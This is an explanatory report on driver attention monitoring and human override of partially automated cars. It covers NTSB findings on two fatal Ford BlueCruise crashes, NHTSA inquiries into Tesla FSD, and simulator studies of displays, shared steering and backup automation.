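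The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. Software estimates which way the head is turned and, if the eyes are clearly visible, where they are pointing. It then matches that direction to a zone of the cabin. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the central screen, the instrument panel, the side windows and the footwells. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive.

Tracking the eyes matters because people often look away without turning their heads. Researchers call these glances "lizard" glances, and those in which the head moves "owl" glances. Biondi and colleagues summarize a study of everyday driving in which lizard glances were far more common, so a camera that tracks only the head would miss many distractions.

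Cameras seem to work better than steering sensors. Biondi and colleagues also describe an American Automobile Association test in which two camera systems did better than two steering-based ones, though none of the four was fully accurate. In another study, researchers developed four algorithms that combined glances with data such as speed and steering. These were about 50 percent accurate when drivers were not distracted, and one fell to 30 percent when distraction was high.

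A camera also needs a clear view of the driver's eyes. Tesla's manual warns that its camera monitoring will not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

### From the first alert to a controlled stop

Most camera systems use a glance timer, which measures how long the driver has been looking away. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both of the 2024 crashes, has a limit of five seconds.

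| Driver's gaze | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Off the road for 5 seconds | Shows a visual alert, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument panel |
| Still on the instrument panel 3 seconds later | Adds the chime |
| Still off the road | Adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel |
| Still off the road after these alerts | Brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines |

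A glance timer alone is a slow way to prevent a collision. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) looks away just as a stationary car comes into view. If the alert comes after five seconds and the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to brake, the driver's car travels 195 metres before it starts to slow, and then 60 metres under full braking. Shortening the limit to three seconds reduces the total from 255 to 195 metres, which may still be too far. A timer is more useful for discouraging long glances than for preventing a particular collision.

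The last step, the controlled stop, is necessary because an unconscious or sleeping driver may not respond to any alert. But stopping in a motorway lane is as risky for these cars as for a robotaxi, and the driver behind may be relying on automation that handles stationary vehicles badly. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer if the car can change lanes reliably.

Some cars also have a lockout, which stops drivers from using the automation after they have ignored too many warnings. Tesla added one to Autopilot's steering feature as part of a recall of about 2.03 million vehicles in December 2023. A lockout gives drivers a reason to take the first warning seriously. It suits drivers who keep texting, but it is much less suitable for those who keep nodding off, because they should stop and rest but badly need steering assistance until they do.

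Poorly worded warnings can make inattention worse. According to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, some Teslas respond to signs of drowsiness with a message to stay focused while using FSD. The US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that tired drivers might read the message as advice to switch FSD on.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

The San Antonio crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, when the Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The monitoring system saved a record of where he was looking during the last five seconds, which the NTSB breaks down as follows. The distances are calculated from the car's speed.

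| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 47 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 53 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 33 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

He looked at the road for one second in total, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in those five seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. He may well have believed this, since he kept looking up.

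The system warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. Three seconds after the second warning, he was looking at the screen. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because the first warning came after he had looked away for at least five seconds, and most of that time was before the 30-second period.

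The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., on a motorway in Philadelphia. A Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of an Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

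For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the windscreen. But an image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. She was also impaired by alcohol, so she could have been looking at the road and still failed to respond.

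Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car to test whether the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. When he looked at a phone on top of the wheel, the system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it could not see the phone. It estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held there is in much the same direction as the road.

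Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. With full braking on a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 72 mph but only about 27 metres from 45 mph. The Ford had a feature that could adjust its cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the feature on, they could set the car to drive 20 mph over the limit.

### A timer that forgets

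In the Mach-E, the five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects that the driver has looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver can therefore look away for most of a journey without an alert, as long as they keep glancing up.

Alternatively, a car can add up the time the driver spends looking away from the road. Under a rule used by Euro NCAP, a European organization that rates new cars for safety, the car should recognize distraction when these glances total ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver has looked ahead for two seconds.

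Suppose a driver reads a message in four-second glances, looking up for 0.4 seconds in between.

| Time | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | Accumulated time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.0 seconds | Phone | 4.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| 4.0 to 4.4 seconds | Road | 0 | 4.0 seconds |
| 4.4 to 8.4 seconds | Phone | 4.0 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| 8.4 to 8.8 seconds | Road | 0 | 8.0 seconds |
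| 8.8 to 10.8 seconds | Phone | 2.0 seconds | 10.0 seconds: alert |

Ford's timer never reaches five seconds, however long the driver keeps this up. In an hour, the driver would watch the road for about five and a half minutes. The accumulating timer reaches its limit after 10.8 seconds.

Attentive drivers would rarely set off an accumulating timer. Someone who spends one second in every four checking mirrors and the speedometer looks ahead for three seconds at a time, so the count keeps restarting. But drivers can also learn to avoid this alert while paying little attention. Euro NCAP separately requires an alert when a single glance away lasts longer than three seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and then ahead for two would trigger neither alert, yet would spend 59 percent of the time looking away. That is still much less than the 96 percent or so that Ford's timer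 allows.

An accumulating timer might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The glances that triggered the driver's two alerts lasted at least ten seconds in total, so the timer could have reached its limit by the second alert, but Ford's system warned him then anyway. If he had looked ahead for two seconds between those glances, the timer would have restarted and reached its limit later, or not at all.

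The two-second requirement might have helped more if Ford had also required it to end an alert. The driver would then have had to watch the road steadily after the second alert, when the Honda was still more than 200 metres ahead. The crash still supports the NTSB's general point that a car should judge attention from a pattern of glances rather than only the latest one.

### What the NTSB recommended and what Ford said

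The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitoring systems in its new vehicles warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and space alerts so that drivers' eyes are off the road as briefly as possible. The agency also asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with Level 2 automation.

The NTSB also recommended changes to the automation itself. Drivers can currently switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB wants Ford to keep this feature on whenever BlueCruise is driving, and to set stricter limits on speeding that account for traffic and the complexity of the road. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise did not tighten its alert thresholds for a work zone with narrow lanes and a lower speed limit.

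These changes are sensible, but NTSB recommendations are not binding. These ones also cover only new vehicles, so even if Ford adopts them all, people who already own a Mach-E may keep the existing timer.

To explain the failure to brake, Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking based on radar and a camera to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to respond at high speed in the dark. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond the system's abilities. But a carmaker that knows its car may not brake for a stationary vehicle at night has all the more reason to make sure that the driver is looking.

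The NTSB also credited Ford for using a camera as well as steering torque in BlueCruise, which is better than torque alone, and for limiting hands-free mode to mapped highways. The agency notes that Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, had both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems, even though its timer resets after a fifth of a second.

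### What rules and ratings require

Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, during both manual driving and partial automation. Level 2 systems in the EU must also meet UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring.

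| | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Condition for approving Level 2 systems in Europe and other places that apply it | Monitoring of hands and eyes, escalating warnings, and a controlled stop if the driver does not respond |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but necessary for a top safety rating | Glances longer than 3 seconds, repeated glances totalling 10 seconds in 30, and phone use, including phones held at the wheel |
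| IIHS | Voluntary rating of Level 2 systems | Accuracy of head and eye tracking, detection of a driver holding a phone-sized object, and resistance to tricks such as a weight on the wheel |

The three differ mainly in purpose. A regulation bars the sale of cars that fail, while a rating rewards carmakers for doing better than the law requires and can change more quickly. Euro NCAP's limits address both faults in Ford's system fairly directly. IIHS puts more emphasis on drivers who deliberately cheat, which matters because a system can measure gaze accurately and still be easy to fool.

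American carmakers could meet Euro NCAP's criteria voluntarily, but buyers would have trouble telling which ones had. The NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports have reached different conclusions about some of the same vehicles. In 2020 it recommended that NHTSA and SAE International develop a common standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could develop a standard alone. NHTSA presented its first research results that November.

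### Whether alerts change behaviour

Alerts are good at getting drivers to do what the car measures. During the San Antonio trip, the Ford twice alerted its driver to put his hands on the wheel when it left hands-free mode, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds. But these alerts did not make him watch the road for the rest of the trip. A quick response to an alert is therefore poor evidence of lasting attention, although one driver's record cannot show how common this pattern is.

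Observations of more drivers suggest that a first warning does little to deter people from taking their hands off the wheel. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025) in which drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Some of these drivers may have had a hand on the wheel without applying enough force. Others may have learned that the first warning has no consequences and begun to treat it as a reminder to touch the wheel.

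A warning every three minutes may also become easy to ignore. If most warnings come when nothing is wrong on the road, drivers have good reason to see them as a nuisance and may respond just as casually to one that matters. A carmaker could reduce this problem by measuring attention more accurately, so that attentive drivers get fewer warnings and distracted drivers cannot dismiss one with a touch.

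Drivers' beliefs about the car may also make the alerts less effective. In an IIHS survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent. Those who felt more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. The survey doesn't show whether the comfort or the behavior came first, but someone who thinks the car can drive itself will probably see an alert as an interruption rather than a safety warning.

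According to Soha, drivers have covered Tesla's cabin camera with a folded banknote or worn sunglasses to confuse it. Digital Trends mentions reports of owners who fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. These cases show that cheating is possible, but the people who post such tricks online may be unusual.

There is little evidence on whether stronger warnings prevent crashes. Tesla's 2023 recall made Autopilot's visual alerts more prominent and added checks and the lockout. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had them, so the update did not prevent every crash. Finding out whether it prevented any would require comparing crash rates per mile before and after the update, and allowing for other software changes over the same period.

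Drivers might also adapt to monitoring systems over a longer period than most experiments last. Biondi and colleagues noted in 2023 that this was an open question and that the systems' safety benefits remained unproven. They cited an estimate that the technology could prevent thousands of deaths, but that depends on drivers still responding to the alerts after getting used to them.

### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

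A car may also need to warn an attentive driver that its sensors are failing. FSD relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when their visibility is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it does this soon enough in glare, dust or fog.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Even a quick driver needs a few seconds to take over and brake at motorway speed, so a last-moment warning is almost useless.

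The driver can't easily make up for a late warning, because they can't tell what the car's cameras are missing. With low sun and a good visor, the driver may see the vehicle ahead clearly and not know that the car doesn't. In several other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD either lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it. The car can't warn about a vehicle it hasn't detected, so it has to warn when its view deteriorates, before there is any particular hazard. That will mean more warnings on safe, sunny evenings, but this is better than warning too late or not at all.

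Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and found that the update might have made a difference in three of them. NHTSA also thinks that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

The agency opened this inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). In July, it sent Tesla a 24-part request for information and sought, among other items, an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" (Electrek, 2026). Tesla stopped fitting radar to its cars in 2021, so the document might show what the company knew about the limits of cameras.

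The request also covers a 2024 change to the poor-visibility alert, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. Tesla reportedly made the alert yellow instead of red and removed its sound. If so, a driver looking at the road would be more likely to miss it. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave the company more time for some of them, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In mid-October the inquiry was still at the engineering stage, according to Digital Trends.

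### Traffic violations that a driver may not be able to catch

NHTSA's other inquiry into FSD, into traffic violations, covers about 2.9 million cars. Of the 58 incidents in the opening document, 14 were crashes, and 23 people were injured. The document describes six crashes in which a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light. In at least some of these, the car seems to have stopped first and then set off again. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

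Whether a driver can prevent such a violation depends on how it begins. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to start braking or steering after the car does something unexpected.

| What the car does | What happens if the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|
| Sets off from a red light at 2 metres per second squared, with crossing traffic 6 metres ahead | The car can stop about 3 metres short of the traffic |
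| Approaches a red light at 34 mph without slowing | The driver has about half a second to decide that the car is not going to brake |
| Moves towards the oncoming lane, 0.8 metres away, with a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared | The car crosses the line after about 1.3 seconds, before the driver reacts |

The second row assumes that the car normally starts to brake 45 metres before the light and needs 15 metres to stop under full braking. At 34 mph, or 15 metres per second, it covers the 30 metres in between in two seconds, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds of that to react.

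These figures are rough, but they show why no single solution will work for every case. An attentive driver has a fair chance of stopping a car that sets off against a red light. The same driver may have almost no chance of keeping the car out of the oncoming lane, although they might still steer it back before another vehicle arrives. Better gaze monitoring wouldn't help in the second case, because the driver is already watching the road. Tesla would have to prevent the manoeuvre or show it to the driver before it begins.

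NHTSA is examining the warning and time that drivers had, as well as how well FSD detects and displays traffic signals. Some owners complained that the car gave no sign of what it was about to do. Complaints are not a random sample of drives, so they can't show how often this happens. The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, and the agency sent Tesla a request for information in December 2025. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (October 2026) still listed the review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents among Tesla's regulatory problems. Neither inquiry had led to a recall by then.

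### What gaze monitoring cannot detect

A camera can estimate where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver's mind is wandering. It also can't identify a driver who sees an obstacle and expects the car to brake, like those who crashed on the Swedish test track with their eyes on the road.

Driver monitoring can also miss impairment. The NTSB notes that Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or alcohol. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering manually. It is therefore unavailable when the automation is steering and the driver has less to keep them awake.

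Cameras can also look for signs of sleep, such as long eye closures, but they may miss these signs if the driver's eyes are hidden. In July 2026, somebody filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car. In October, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends, the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on at the time of the crash. The car's data may show whether it was, and whether the monitoring system had tried to wake him.

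The NTSB wants all new vehicles to detect alcohol-impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. That would address part of what went wrong in Philadelphia more directly than a better glance timer, because a drunk driver who looks up promptly at every alert may still react too slowly to stop the car. NHTSA has missed a legal deadline for requiring such technology.

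## Showing what the car expects and sharing control

Gaze monitoring can get a driver to look back at the road, but a driver who is already watching may still expect the car to brake when it won't. That driver needs to know what the car has detected and what it plans to do, early enough to disagree. A display can show some of this information. The car can also ask the driver a question, let the driver steer along with it, or leave the driving to the human and step in only when they are distracted.

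Many experiments on these designs measure how much people trust the car. This is a poor substitute for counting overrides, because a design can raise trust without reducing how often drivers fail to override the car when they should.

### Boxes around objects and a line for the path

Driving software detects objects, predicts where they will go and plans a path, and a display can show the result of any of these steps. If a stalled car ahead has no box around it on the display, the software has probably not detected it. If the car has a box but the planned path runs through it, the software has detected the car but planned a bad path.

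*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays on 48 drivers in a moving simulator, split into four groups of 12. One group saw coloured boxes around whatever the car had detected, another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both and the last saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures, such as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds. During a failure, the box was missing, the line ran into the hazard, or both.

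The line raised drivers' trust by about 16 points, compared with an overall average of 46, and the line and boxes together raised it by 21. Boxes alone did not clearly raise trust, but they raised situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is around the car and what will happen next) by 0.6 points, compared with an overall average of 5.2. Adding the line to the boxes lowered awareness, perhaps because it cluttered the view.

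Drivers took over in about 85 percent of the recorded failures, and the type of display had no statistically significant direct effect. Drivers who reported more awareness did take over more often, so Wang and colleagues infer that the displays help indirectly, by raising awareness. The gain in time looks small, since each extra point of awareness went with taking over 0.16 seconds earlier, and the boxes added 0.6 points, which would make takeovers about a tenth of a second earlier. Drivers also rated their awareness after they knew how each event had ended, so success may have made them feel they had been aware all along.

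With 12 drivers per display, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it doesn't show that the displays are useless. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jung and colleagues (2023) in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve responses to silent failures. The trust result is less reassuring, because the green line made people trust the car more even though it failed six times in one drive.

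The effect of the boxes on needless overrides is unknown, because the researchers classed takeovers outside the failures as errors but did not include them in their outcome measures. Boxes could plausibly reduce such overrides. In the JARI simulator, drivers often stepped in because they could not tell whether the car had detected a distant oncoming vehicle, and a box around that vehicle would have shown them that it had.

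Boxes around detected objects leave the driver with the awkward task of noticing what the car has missed. They also don't reveal a wrong prediction. In the 2016 bus collision, the Google car had detected the bus, so a box would have appeared around it and might have reassured the test driver.

### A display for "expecting the bus to yield"

A display can expose that kind of error only if it shows what the car assumes about the other driver. For the merge in Mountain View, a rear camera view near the mirror, where the driver is already looking, could highlight the bus and show the words "Expecting the bus to yield". A line across the lane could mark where the bus should have begun to slow.

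The message has to appear early. If the driver takes 1 second to notice and read it, 2.5 seconds to decide, and 1.2 seconds to react and stop a car moving at walking pace, the total is 4.7 seconds. In that time, a bus at 15 mph covers about 32 metres and one at 30 mph covers 63. In Mountain View, contact came about three seconds after the test driver saw the bus, so a message at that moment would have been too late. But a car at the kerb can wait and show the message for 3.5 seconds before it moves.

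If the bus crosses the line without slowing, the car should brake by itself, because it can measure the bus's speed better than a person looking in a mirror. The message is for information the car may not have, for example that the bus driver is looking the other way or that buses on this route rarely let anyone in.

Displaying every prediction would overwhelm the driver. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which showing the car's own planned path raised trust but showing other road users' predicted paths raised cognitive load. The car should therefore display only the predictions that would lead to a collision if they were wrong.

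More explanation doesn't always raise trust. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), people trusted the car most when explanations helped them understand the current situation. Also explaining what would happen next added little. The experiment measured trust, satisfaction and mental workload, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation leads to better overrides.

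The main weakness of the bus message is that the driver may agree with it even when it is wrong. The Mountain View test driver also expected the bus to yield and might have found the message comforting. "Will hit the bus unless it slows" would be better wording, because it states what happens if the prediction is wrong. But a driver who has seen the prediction come true 99 times may stop reading the message. Nobody should assume that the display works until researchers have shown drivers some false predictions and counted how many they reject.

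Drivers also bring beliefs about the car that a screen may not change. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, had 16 people use Level 2 and simulated Level 3 automation on a public highway near Gothenburg. In the Level 3 simulation, a driver hidden in the back seat drove the car. Each participant tried two interfaces, one redesigned to make the car's abilities and the driver's duties clearer. With both, some participants made errors or were confused about which mode was active, and the researchers traced much of this to ideas people had formed beforehand. The redesign did not eliminate errors, even with written information and a briefing before the drive. It may still have prevented some, since the study was not designed to compare the interfaces.

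### Showing how uncertain the car is

An uncertainty display shows how likely the car is to be wrong, for example with a row of bars that shrinks in fog. It is useful if it helps drivers match their trust in the car to its reliability.

Experiments have found mixed effects on trust when drivers are shown the car's uncertainty. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, a simple humanlike symbol for uncertainty raised both situation awareness and trust in one study. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars lowered trust, but drivers who saw them took control sooner.

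A display that lowers drivers' trust may be working as it should. Suppose drivers rate their trust at 5 out of 7 in both clear weather and fog, although the car drives much worse in fog. One display lowers both ratings to 4. Another leaves the clear-weather rating at 5 and lowers the fog rating to 3. Average trust is 4 with either display, so reporting only the average would hide the fact that only the second display improved calibration.

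Taking control sooner is more directly relevant to missed overrides, but a driver who takes over sooner in a real failure may also take over more often when nothing is wrong. Drivers can probably make some use of a stated probability, since participants in a simulator study by Zhang, Hong and colleagues followed the system's advice more when it announced a higher accuracy.

Bars are a crude way to show the probabilities that matter here. In the earlier obstacle example, a driver should brake once the chance of failure exceeds 1 percent. A bar showing a 98 percent chance of success looks almost the same as one showing 99.8 percent, but the driver should override the car only in the first case. A display could instead change colour at the threshold, but then the system would already be determining when the driver should brake, and the car might as well slow down by itself.

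Abstract symbols can also fail to show where the uncertainty comes from. A driver who sees the bars shrink does not know whether to look at the lorry ahead or the faded lane markings. An overlay on the object itself would show them where to look, but it would also add clutter to the display.

Uncertainty displays don't help when the car is wrong but its confidence is high. A car that has not detected a stationary vehicle may report no uncertainty about it. NHTSA's inquiry into FSD in poor visibility concerns a similar weakness. In such cases, drivers who have learned to rely on an uncertainty display may be worse off than drivers who never had one, because they will take a high confidence reading as evidence that nothing is wrong.

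### Asking the driver about the gap

When a car's automation has low confidence in a merge, it could prompt the driver with "Is this gap safe?" and keep control while it waits for an answer. The driver judges the gap without taking the wheel, which avoids the rushed steering that can follow a takeover. If no answer comes, the car does not merge.

Bayes' theorem shows when it is worth asking the driver whether a gap is safe. As an invented example, suppose the driver answers "unsafe" for 80 percent of unsafe gaps and 10 percent of safe ones, and the car should go only if the chance that the gap is unsafe is below 1 percent.

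| Car's own estimate that the gap is unsafe | Without asking | After "safe" | After "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | Goes | 0.02 percent: goes | 0.8 percent: goes |
| 0.5 percent | Goes | 0.1 percent: goes | 3.9 percent: waits |
| 2 percent | Waits | 0.5 percent: goes | 14 percent: waits |
| 10 percent | Waits | 2.4 percent: waits | 47 percent: waits |

In the top and bottom rows, the driver's answer makes no difference, so the car should not ask. In the second row, the driver can stop a merge that the car would otherwise have made. In the third, the driver can only allow a merge when the car would otherwise have waited, which saves time but adds risk. Of 1,000 such gaps, 20 are unsafe. The driver would approve 4 of the unsafe gaps and 882 of the safe ones, and reject the other 98 safe gaps.

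The calculation assumes that the driver and the car make unrelated errors. At the kerb in Mountain View, the test driver would probably have answered "safe", making the same error as the car. A narrower question such as "Is the bus slowing?" might be better, because the driver would have to look for evidence instead of giving an opinion they already hold. The car's risk estimate must also reflect its uncertainty. If the car had put the chance of danger at 0.1 percent, it would not have asked the driver.

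People need time to answer well. In the study by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, people made worse choices under time pressure. This is only indirect evidence, because in that study the system gave advice and the person made the choice. Still, it suggests that a car should ask the driver questions while it is stationary or has room to stop. On a motorway, with a stalled car three seconds ahead, a question would take time the driver needs to brake.

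Drivers may also fall into the habit of answering "yes" to get moving. A company would have to check whether drivers still refuse unsafe gaps after months of mostly safe ones.

### Steering together

In traded control, either the driver or the automation steers at any given moment. For example, a firm turn of the wheel may switch the automated steering off. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, and the car responds to the sum of the two. The driver can feel through the wheel which way the automation is steering and can push against it without switching it off.

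*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared control with traded control in a simulator with 24 people aged 23 to 36. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road and overtook slower traffic while other vehicles approached. In each automated run, it failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards them without warning. Each person completed four runs with each type of control, and could steer but not brake.

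Under traded control, the threshold for overriding the automation was only 0.2 newton metres, about the torque a 100-gram weight would produce hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. Once the driver exceeded it, the automation stopped steering completely. It began to resume steering gradually after the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for a second.

With shared control, drivers reacted faster, had more time to collision and applied less peak force. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.3 standard deviations, while the gain in time to collision was a modest 0.35. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they counted a reaction as starting when the driver's force opposed the car's, so a driver who merely held the wheel still as the car began to turn could count as having reacted. Time to collision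 is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how the study defined a reaction.

Participants also tended to report more trust, safety and control with shared steering, though these comparisons were exploratory. Their sense of control was a poor guide to performance, since across the runs people felt more in control when they had reacted later. George and colleagues had expected the opposite.

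Because every automated run contained a failure, the experiment provides little evidence about needless overrides or about drivers who have stopped expecting trouble. The researchers do not present their versions as state-of-the-art, and they warn that the results may not apply to other drivers. The results are still encouraging for missed overrides, if the driver's hands are on the wheel.

Some participants complained that the wheel resisted them, which is a drawback of sharing control with the automation. If the driver pulls left to avoid an obstacle and the automation pulls right, the forces can cancel out and the car may drive straight into the obstacle. The automation should therefore yield as the driver applies more force, so that the driver can always override it.

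Requiring drivers to push the wheel harder to override the automation makes accidental overrides rarer but delays deliberate ones. Suppose a driver's torque on the wheel grows by 5 newton metres every second. The driver reaches a threshold of 0.2 newton metres almost at once, but takes 0.6 seconds to reach a threshold of 3 newton metres. At motorway speed, the car travels about 18 metres in those 0.6 seconds. Shared steering makes a high threshold less necessary, because a bump from a knee moves the wheel slightly and leaves the automation on.

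Systems that stay on after a small correction also make drivers less likely to let go of the wheel while the steering assistance is off. But these systems can return to their original plan too soon. At 50 km/h, a car 4.5 metres long takes about 2.3 seconds to pass a two-metre-long motorcycle travelling at 40 km/h. A driver who steers clear and then relaxes for a second could still be alongside when the automation starts to steer back towards the rider.

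The automation in the experiment followed a path recorded in advance, so it could not adapt to the driver's correction. A better system would treat the correction as a sign that it has missed something. It could keep the new distance from the centre of the lane until the driver steers back, or at least until the car has passed whatever the driver was avoiding.

### When the human drives and the automation is the backup

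All these designs leave the human checking the automation for long periods. With backup automation, the human drives instead, which keeps them involved, and the automation takes control only when a camera detects that they are distracted.

*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) tested two ways of switching control according to whether the driver was watching the road. The 31 participants had to change CDs while driving a simulated car at 70 km/h. In the backup version, automated steering took over when they had looked away for 1.5 seconds and returned control once they had watched the road for 4.5 seconds. In the forced version, the car steered itself until they looked away, then made them steer. Participants kept closer to the middle of the lane with the backup than when they drove manually. They strayed further in the forced version and preferred the backup.

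The poor result for forced manual driving matters because the researchers had found that many 2017 models with Level 2 automation responded to inattention by returning control to the driver. That may discourage distraction in the long run, but it puts a distracted driver in control of the car. The simulated road had no traffic or obstacles, however, so the experiment tested only how well the car stayed in its lane.

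In a larger study from the same university in Delft, *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) added obstacles. They assigned 91 students to seven groups and analysed data from 89. Two groups supervised Level 2 automation, one with a hand on the wheel and one without. Four groups drove with different kinds of backup, and one drove with no automation. Everybody also had to remember numbers and enter them on a laptop beside the simulator.

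Each drive lasted less than three minutes, and the automation was programmed to drive into two obstacles. The first, a fallen tree, appeared after about one minute and gave the driver roughly five seconds to respond. The second, a stalled motorcycle, appeared a minute later and gave the driver about two seconds.

| Group | Drivers | Fallen tree | Stalled motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 13 | 10 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
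| Supervising, one hand on the wheel | 13 | 2 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
| Driving with backup (four groups) | 51 | 30 collided | 15 collided |
| Driving without automation | 12 | None collided | None collided |

The supervisors failed to respond in 16 of 52 cases, or 31 percent. The experimenters judged that drivers with backup did not notice the obstacle or did not try to avoid it in 3 of 102 cases, or 3 percent. Drivers with backup were visually distracted 54 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the supervisors and 53 percent for people driving without automation. This supports the claim that people pay more attention when they are driving.

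The figures of 31 and 3 percent are not directly comparable, because the first comes from records of steering and braking and the second comes from an experimenter's notes on drivers who crashed. In another five collisions, nobody could establish whether the driver was aware of the obstacle.

The backup groups had 45 collisions and the manual drivers had none. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the collisions to malfunctions. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control. These were failed overrides, and they point to a serious flaw in returning control on the basis of gaze, although the paper treats them as artefacts of the prototype. Because of a programming error, drivers had to watch the road for four seconds before the automation returned control, twice as long as intended. They had only two seconds to avoid the motorcycle, so even the intended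 delay would have used all of that time.

The researchers also compared two triggers. One started the backup whenever the driver looked away for too long. The other also required a predicted collision or departure from the road, which cut the share of the drive under automated control from 56 to 17 percent. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the stricter trigger did not harm safety, judging by time off the road and drivers' ratings. But 20 of 25 drivers with the stricter trigger hit the tree, compared with 10 of 26 with the simpler one. The automation was driving at impact in 17 of those 20 collisions. Waiting for a predicted collision probably meant the automation often took over just as the driver needed to steer.

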